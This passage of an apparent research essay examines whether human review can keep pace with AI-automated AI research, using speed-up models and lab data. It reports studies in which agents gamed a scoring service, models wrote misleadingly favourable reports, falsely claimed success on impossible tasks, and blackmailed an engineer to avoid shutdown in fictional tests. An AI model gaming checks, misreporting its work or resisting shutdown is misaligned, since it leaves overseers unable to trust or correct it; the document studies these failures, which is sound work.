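Slower development lowers s, and AI help lowers d. Under staged review, the next generation waits for the check, so an error that the check finds isn't passed on, however fast the research runs. If the check misses an error, the wait still gives people more time to notice it in some other way. A one-month check lengthens each generation from 1.2 months to 2.2, which lowers the overall speed-up from 10 to about 5.5.

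The formula assumes that d stays the same when research speeds up, which is true only of some errors. Customer complaints, outside audits and careful reading take as long as before. Other errors are found when a later experiment fails, and faster research brings that experiment sooner. Suppose that half a month of the original two is human work and the other month and a half shrinks tenfold. Then d falls to 0.65 months and the exposure to 0.54 generations, a third of the earlier figure but still about three times the figure at the old pace. Mistakes about alignment seldom make a later experiment fail, so faster research probably shortens d least for them, and any error that nobody ever notices carries into every later generation.

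AI help may also leave people less able to catch errors later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much to invest in its staff's ability to catch errors. When the checker improves, human skill adds less, so the organisation invests no more in it and sometimes less. If the checker then fails, staff may catch fewer errors than they would have before it improved. This result holds, for example, when a working checker already detects at least half of the errors. The organisation still has good reason to adopt the better checker, because its expected costs fall.

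In the running example, noticing an error might take two weeks when the checker works and four months when it fails. The average delay would stay below the original two months unless the checker failed on more than about 43% of errors, so AI help would be a clear gain on average. But the errors that took four months would be the ones the checker was worst at detecting, not a random selection, and several could arise together.

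### Amdahl's law and the time reserved for review

A laboratory that insisted on human review could not reach any speed-up it liked. If review takes up a fraction f of the old cycle and all other work runs k times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / k).

Suppose that required review takes 10% of a 12-month cycle, or 1.2 months, and that nobody can shorten it. If the other 10.8 months of work runs ten times faster, it takes 1.08 months. The whole cycle then takes 2.28 months, which is 5.3 times faster than before. If the other work runs a hundred times faster, the whole cycle is 9.2 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the cycle would last 1.2 months, so it cannot become more than ten times faster.

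The maximum overall speedup equals one divided by the share of the work that cannot speed up. A share of one quarter limits the speedup to four times, and one fifth limits it to five times. The LessWrong post *AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that disagreements about AI's effect on knowledge work depend heavily on this share, which has little to do with the technology. In AI research, the developer partly controls this share by deciding how much review to require.

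In this model, reviewers have 1.2 months per cycle however fast the other work gets, and the rest of the work waits for them. They lose time only if the developer shortens or skips the review. For example, a twentyfold speed-up would require a cycle of 0.6 months, so the developer would have to cut review time by at least half even if everything else happened instantly.

The pressure to cut review would be strong. When the other work runs a hundred times faster, review grows from 10% of the cycle to 92%, so managers would easily identify it as the cause of delays. Writing about code review in February 2026, the software developer Armin Ronacher saw two ways to address the problem. A project can limit how much work comes in. The open-source project Pi does this by automatically closing proposed changes from people it does not already trust. Or machines can review the code as they write it,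 so that people see only work that has already passed a very critical check.

Review can also become less thorough without becoming shorter. If a cycle contains ten times as many experiments as before, the same 1.2 months gives each experiment a tenth of the attention unless the laboratory hires more reviewers. With less attention per experiment, the review finds less. A developer could avoid the delay by starting the next stage of research before review is complete, but that work may then build on an error the review has not yet caught, as in the exposure formula.

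### What ten agreeing studies are worth

Bowkis and colleagues raised the problem of ten papers that share an assumption, and simple arithmetic can show how large it is. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, then runs ten studies, each with a result three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, each multiplies the odds of safety by three, so ten make the odds 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 0.002%.

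Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, perhaps that the model cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, the studies provide no information and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.002% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

This is almost 3,000 times the first answer, although every study and every result is the same. Ten more studies that relied on the same assumption would barely change the overall risk, but work that reduced the chance of the assumption being false from 10% to 2% would lower it to about 1%. Alternatively, the developer could base five of the studies on a second, unrelated assumption that also had a 10% chance of being false. The chance that both assumptions were false would be only 1%, and the overall risk would be about 0.6%.

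The 5% figure treats the doubt about the assumption as fixed, but ten favourable results in a row are also evidence about the assumption. Suppose that, when the assumption is true, a study favours safety 75% of the time for a safe model and 25% of the time for an unsafe one. Even a safe model would then produce ten favourable results out of ten only about 6% of the time. If a false assumption would make every study look favourable, as could happen with a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, the perfect record makes the assumption more doubtful and raises the risk to about 40%. If a false assumption would instead make the results random, the record supports the assumption and the risk falls to about 0.2%. A developer who counts favourable studies without considering what a false assumption would do to the results could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of 200.

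### Estimates of the speed-up

Published estimates of s, the speed-up in the exposure formula, differ widely. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Its rough guess was that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. That would make s three to six, which with the values above gives an exposure of 0.5 to 1 generation.

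Whether research would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. With no physical limit, progress in this case would become infinite after eight months.

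Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Data on image recognition give a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. After considering other fields and kinds of improvement, Forethought put r at about 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year when the historical gains were made, and some of the gains may have depended on that. The final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

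Reviewers could fall behind whether AI research speeds up or slows down. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, yet AI capacity would still grow about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r were 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days. The argument about oversight holds if research stays fast long enough for errors to build up, even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

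Two obvious obstacles to such speeds are that experiments use computing power and that training a frontier model can take months. Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Developers could also use efficiency gains to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. These replies are plausible, but as long as training remained slow, it would limit how far review could fall behind. If no generation could take less than two months, an error that took two months to notice could reach only about one generation.

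Lermen uses a simpler model in which AI research capability grows in proportion to its current level, so its growth is exponential. He also points out that progress is already fast before full automation. Computing power doubles every seven months, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Together, these trends double effective computing power every 3.7 months.

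*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. In its model, advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, when growth in the model becomes infinite. The model can indicate whether growth accelerates, but it does not give a speed-up for AI research to use directly in the exposure formula.

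In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions the assumption, common in standard models, that adding researchers can always speed up progress. Even an unlimited number of engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. AI experiments also have steps that depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work without repeating it. Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation greatly, and thinks AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. But if the ability to divide up research improves too slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

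No one has properly measured this limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. The results would help reviewers as well as forecasters, because duplicated work gives reviewers more to read without adding much progress. Limits of this kind would reduce the number of generations exposed to an error, but people would still have to read almost as much.

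Another objection is that these forecasts look more exact than they are. A later Forethought forecast gave about a 60% chance that an explosion in software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a critic accepted that crude estimates can be useful but said that the crudeness of these ones needed far more emphasis in a 40-page paper with repeated random simulations. The criticism is fair and also applies to the exposure formula. In the example, an error reaches half a generation on average at a speed-up of three and 1.7 generations at a speed-up of ten, so uncertainty about the speed-up alone changes the answer more than threefold.

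## Experiments on errors in AI-run research and on the people who check it

The exposure formula assumes that some errors pass the checks and that people take time to notice them. Researchers can test parts of this by giving AI agents a problem with a measurable answer and examining what they submit, or by comparing how much people understand after working with and without AI.

### Nine agents and a performance gap

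In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 do alignment research with little human direction. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the answers. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

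The measure of success was the performance gap recovered. Researchers first measure how accurate the weak teacher is, then how accurate the strong model becomes when it trains on correct answers. The score is the share of that gap the strong model closes when it has only the teacher's unreliable answers:

(accuracy with weak supervision − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

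As a made-up example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the properly trained strong model 80%. A weakly supervised model that scored 0.23 would be right about 65% of the time, and one that scored 0.97 would be right just over 79% of the time.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents shared findings and code as they worked, and reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, which Anthropic puts at $22 per agent-hour.

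The comparison favored the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they had about 110 hours between them and spent them adjusting existing methods. The agents had seven times as long and could invent new methods. But agents are cheap to run and can work in parallel, so a laboratory deciding whether to automate such work would care more about the cost than about whether the comparison was fair.

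It also matters whether the methods work elsewhere. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding data. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

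The method starts from the strong model's own preference between two replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-letter choice and did not let the model reason. The result makes a high score on a small model weak evidence about a large one, where each further test takes longer, though one failed attempt does not prove that such methods cannot scale.

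The experiment also offers some evidence on whether copies of one model do more correlated research than separate human groups, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. When the nine agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the model on its own labels. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, which took little effort, the agents kept pursuing different ideas and the scores rose faster. This is only indirect evidence of correlated errors, because similar ideas do not always contain the same mistakes.

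### How the agents gamed the score

The agents did not have the correct labels for the test data. They could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a score. They found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem.

Some agents used patterns in the data, such as the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often the right one. In coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code, which revealed the answers without the weak teacher. In other cases, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever version scored best. Agents also extracted labels from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

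None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers also set aside test data of a different kind or difficulty, a standard way to catch a method that has only learned the quirks of one dataset. In mathematics and coding, the methods that exploited shortcuts passed this test too, because the same shortcuts worked on both sets of data, which is a small, real example of correlated errors. The researchers ran the main experiment on the chat data because those were harder to game, but agents could score their methods as often as they liked and so could still choose whatever happened to suit the test. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the best method's success on other datasets is better evidence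 that it works.

People caught the agents' tricks and could follow their legitimate methods. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising them would have. This is evidence against any version of the third premise in which checking research takes as long as doing it. Wen and colleagues expect checking to become harder if agents are trained only on outcomes, because nothing would then keep the agents' ideas intelligible.

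The follow-up by Chen and colleagues, in which agents fixed ten known alignment failures, had stronger defences. An agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and it never saw the test questions. Before training, it had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change once the result was known. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected the method if the code did not match the paper.

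Two of their findings are useful to anyone designing a staged review. Agents produced methods that generalised when they had to improve several different benchmarks, but not when they improved only one. The best result in each case was also picked from roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated its score. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random measurement error, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard errors too high. A developer can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh data, but only if the report states how many other methods were tried.

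### Complete research projects

Wen's agents received a well-defined problem and a number to improve. The research group Epoch AI has tested whether agents can take a project from the first idea to a written report. In one trial, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

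Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's produced 35% of the human technique's gain by a generous estimate. Epoch lowered this to 15% after adjusting for the extra training time and excluding gains that came from breaking the task's rules.

The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had struggled to make progress and had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these mechanisms did little or came from earlier work.

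Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. A reviewer could have checked and approved every sentence and still believed that both methods were modest successes. Epoch's staff avoided this mistake because they had the transcripts, knew what a real improvement looked like and checked every result. Researchers working on a new problem would have no finished paper to compare with.

The trial used only one human innovation, so the 15% is a poor guide to what agents can do in general. Newer models have also appeared since. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than either, but it had probably memorised the human paper, and its report did not attribute its method to existing work.

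Epoch has also tried to automate its own jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

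Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It drew a wrong conclusion from accurate data, as in the honesty study imagined by Bowkis and colleagues. An experienced reviewer would probably ask why a fifth of the runs had no answer. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, the same mistake would make a model look safer than it is, and people have less reason to question a reassuring result.

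In November, Epoch published results for six models, including newer releases. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them grade their own research. The tasks came from one organisation, and the models had a single attempt without feedback, which is harder than the conditions in which most laboratories use agents.

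Models do much better when a program can check the answer. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate this length at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of checkable tasks. They also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation problems. So agents can already produce experiments very quickly, but they are less reliable at judging what the experiments mean. The fourth premise depends on that combination, although models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference may shrink.

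### False reports of success, and the human comparison

Some tests measure cheating directly by giving models impossible coding tasks, on which an honest model has to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own documents for two models released earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. These percentages measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to rank the two models. Rates on ordinary work should be much lower, because in these tests cheating is the only way to appear successful.

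Even so, a small share of impossible tasks could produce many false reports if agents do enough work. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks a laboratory assigns are impossible, that an agent falsely reports success on 29% of these, and that it completes all the others. About one in 32 of its reports of success would be false. If the laboratory's agents produced 10,000 such reports a day, about 300 would be false. A reviewer could not tell which from the reports alone, whereas the developers in the tests knew in advance that any report of success would be false.

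Human research also has a high error rate. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an AI system rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles from economics journals, using the data and code released with them. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be a misprint in an appendix, so this is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. But these articles had all been published, and the released data and code made them unusually easy to check. AI research should therefore be compared with a human literature that already contains many unnoticed mistakes, most of which probably do little harm because nothing important depends on them.

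### Training that improved only the test score

In the honesty example, three generations of models were trained against a flawed test and nobody noticed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a score improved more than the behaviour it was meant to measure. In earlier Anthropic research, models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on cases like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the models' results in separate audits.

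Other training worked much better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although the training never put the model itself in such a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an online summary of the work, reports that models at first misbehaved in 22% of cases in a blackmail test. Training on good responses lowered the rate to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to those responses lowered it to 3%. The summary also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

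If Anthropic had looked only at the original test, it would have counted the training on similar cases as progress. The audits revealed the problem because they covered situations that the training had not. A second measure can therefore catch a flaw like the one in the honesty example if it does not share the flaw. The extra test data in Wen's experiment shared the flaw, so the agents' shortcuts passed.

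### Attention and skill under automation

Psychologists studied people who supervise automatic systems long before language models existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that more automation can make a system harder to oversee. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites her work for the point that skills deteriorate without use. An operator who steps in only when the machine fails gets little practice at the work but has to do the hardest part of it.

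A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports instead of looking for evidence. It can lead someone to act on bad advice or to overlook a fault because no alarm sounded. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less of this bias. That suggests a laboratory could improve review by making named people answer for results, although a formal title does not guarantee that its holder feels responsible.

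In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A researcher supervising many agents at once works under those conditions.

Much of this evidence comes from aviation and similar settings, and it doesn't fully apply to research review. A pilot may have seconds to respond, whereas a research reviewer can usually stop and think. But a pilot soon learns whether an instrument was wrong, while a reviewer who approves a mistaken inference about a model's honesty may never find out, and so has little chance to learn when to be suspicious.

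### Learning a programming library with AI

The best recent experiment on skill concerns how people learn, which matters because AI researchers constantly have to learn new tools and methods. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 participants to work with an AI assistant based on GPT-4o and 26 to work without one.

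Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as possible. The assistant could see a participant's code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterwards, all participants took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The standardised difference was 0.74, or about three-quarters of the usual spread between participants (p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would beat a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.3 for the standardised difference. The effect in an earlier pilot with 20 people was 1.7, more than twice as large.

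AI did not save a significant amount of time on average (p = 0.39), though everyone in the AI group finished the second task and four people in the group without AI did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest difference in quiz scores was on debugging, the skill that matters most for catching mistakes in code an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but they plausibly attribute the difference to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them themselves.

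How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
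| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the top row worked in almost the same way as those who delegated everything, except that they also asked follow-up questions. They took about four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked follow-up questions might have learned more anyway.

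The experiment measures what people learn in about half an hour, not how well established experts review code in a field they know, and it does not show whether the difference would last. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that do the work without waiting for questions. The strongest inference for AI research is that if researchers meet each new method through an agent that applies it for them, there will be fewer reviewers who can tell when the agent has applied it wrongly.

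Other experiments had similar results. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but they lost the added ability when they no longer had the AI. In a 2025 study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues, relying on a language model reduced people's recall and mental engagement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies have repeatedly found that AI improves performance immediately but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that the effect depends heavily on how the interaction is designed.

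The same paper cautions that this does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Records of how people use AI at work show what they produce with their existing skills, but not whether they are acquiring new ones. A laboratory could therefore see its output rise every month without noticing that its staff were getting worse at checking it. To find out, it would have to test them without AI, and people may resist that. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

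### Testing reviewers against the clock

None of these experiments gave expert reviewers a fixed amount of time and counted the errors they missed, which would be the most direct test of the third and fourth premises. Researchers could plant known errors in AI-written code, proofs and papers, give groups of experts an hour, a day or a week, and record what each group found. Some of the errors should be mistaken inferences from correct data, since arithmetic slips are easier to spot. The exposure formula could then use a measurement of how detection depends on oversight time instead of an assumed two months.

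Experiments would also have to vary what reviewers can see. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents took projects from idea to finished paper. The study concluded that an automated reviewer could not be trusted on its own, and peer review that examined the underlying research materials as well as the papers found three kinds of failure. Epoch's reviewers likewise needed the models' transcripts to discover the repeated training runs. Reading those materials takes longer than reading a paper, so reviewers on a tight deadline would probably cut the most useful part of the review first.

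Wen, Chen and their colleagues did some of the closest human checking in these experiments, but they were examining agents they had set up themselves and expected to misbehave. Busy staff reviewing routine work would probably find less. The experiments also stop after one step. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, but nobody then used the improved model to build and assess another. To test how errors accumulate, researchers would need to plant a flaw in one small model's training and follow it through several successors, with reviewers who did not know about the flaw.

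## What laboratories, code repositories and researchers report

Laboratories have handed much of their research to AI systems without waiting for such experiments, and their ordinary records provide further evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and open-source projects keep public records of who reviewed each change to their code. These records are mainly relevant to the first three premises, which are that AI does most of the research, that research runs much faster, and that human review does not keep up. They contain little about the errors that reviewers missed.

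### Code and research speed at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution has gaps and automatic code generators, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

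In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. An agent might use 300 lines for something a careful engineer would do in 100. People also find more uses for code when it is easier to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts these fixes as useful work that would not otherwise have happened, so they did not speed up the next model by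 four years.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work are smaller for the pace of research than for individual output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

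Amdahl's law can reconcile these numbers. If writing code took up less than about 57% of research time, making it eight times faster and changing nothing else would make research as a whole less than twice as fast. The rest of the time goes on tasks such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and reviewing code, which Anthropic calls a new bottleneck.

With a speed-up of two and the earlier values of a 12-month generation and two months to notice an error, the exposure formula gives a third of a generation. So the second premise, that research runs many times faster, was not yet true at Anthropic in August. But reviewers' workload seems to have grown much more than the pace of research. If each engineer produces eight times as much code while research is less than twice as fast, each advance comes with at least four times as much code to check, although some of that code matters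 little.

### How much Claude leads, and how well it judges

An AI system can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a separate Anthropic measurement from August 2026, in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On the Epoch AI scale used, an AI system leads if it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. By this standard, the first premise holds for about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that work can count as led by AI even if the person who approves the result does not understand it.

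Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but a session also counts as a success if it contains an error that neither the user nor the judge notices. The rate could therefore rise because agents make fewer mistakes or because people catch fewer of them.

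To test models' research judgment, Anthropic looked for moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It found 129, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

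These percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is another reason to be cautious about using Claude as the judge. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with people, and it suggests that the human advantage in choosing what to do next is shrinking.

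### Agent time and interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure means agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked, counting agents that ran in parallel and those started by other agents.

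This figure measures how long agents run, not how much research they complete. Six hours spent on a dead end count the same as six hours spent solving the problem. But an agent can write far more in an hour than a person can, so the figure may understate how much material agents produce. Usage is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Heavy users therefore have far more agent work to supervise than their colleagues, and an average across the organisation does not show how little attention they may be giving each piece of it.

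OpenAI's data on interventions come closer to measuring oversight. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. This is evidence that researchers do not yet simply accept whatever agents produce.

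The intervention rate is weaker evidence that researchers understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues consider it the closest thing to a published measure of understanding, but a researcher may step in because a program crashed or a number looked odd, without having read any code. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. That is sensible for measuring success, but it probably removes many of the hard-to-supervise tasks where undetected errors are most likely.

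Other OpenAI figures suggest that agents have taken over more of the work of carrying out research than of deciding its direction. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

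Researchers are also asking one another for less help. Posts to one of OpenAI's main technical support channels have declined. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. An Anthropic employee described the same change as the loss of small favours between colleagues. This saves time, but these conversations also helped people learn what others were doing and hear about problems in work they had not reviewed.

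Some of Anthropic's staff describe losing track of their own work. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic selected these remarks, so we can't tell from them how common the experience is. In August 2025, when agents were much weaker, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. It already found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their jobs.

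### The pace of progress in models

In a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) describes another weakness of reports from laboratories. People are more likely to report the cases in which AI helped, so readers cannot tell from the published examples how much it helps on average. An alternative is to check whether the models that the research produces are improving faster.

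METR measures the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length used to double about every seven months. Anthropic's June essay put the more recent doubling time at roughly four months, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR put it at about 3.6. If that rate continued for a year, the length would increase about tenfold.

Task length measures what a model can do, so this does not mean that research is running ten times faster. Task length can grow because developers buy more chips or because human researchers have good ideas. METR explains that working out how much of the acceleration comes from AI doing research would also require estimating those other contributions. The measure also lags behind the research, since an improvement appears only after a developer has built it into a model. A laboratory that waited for this signal before strengthening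 its review would already have trained at least one model at the faster pace.

### Code review in open-source AI projects

Neither company publishes how closely people read agents' work. Open-source projects provide a partial substitute, because anyone can see reviewers' comments on proposed changes. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 code repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. In each quarter, the projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 changes.

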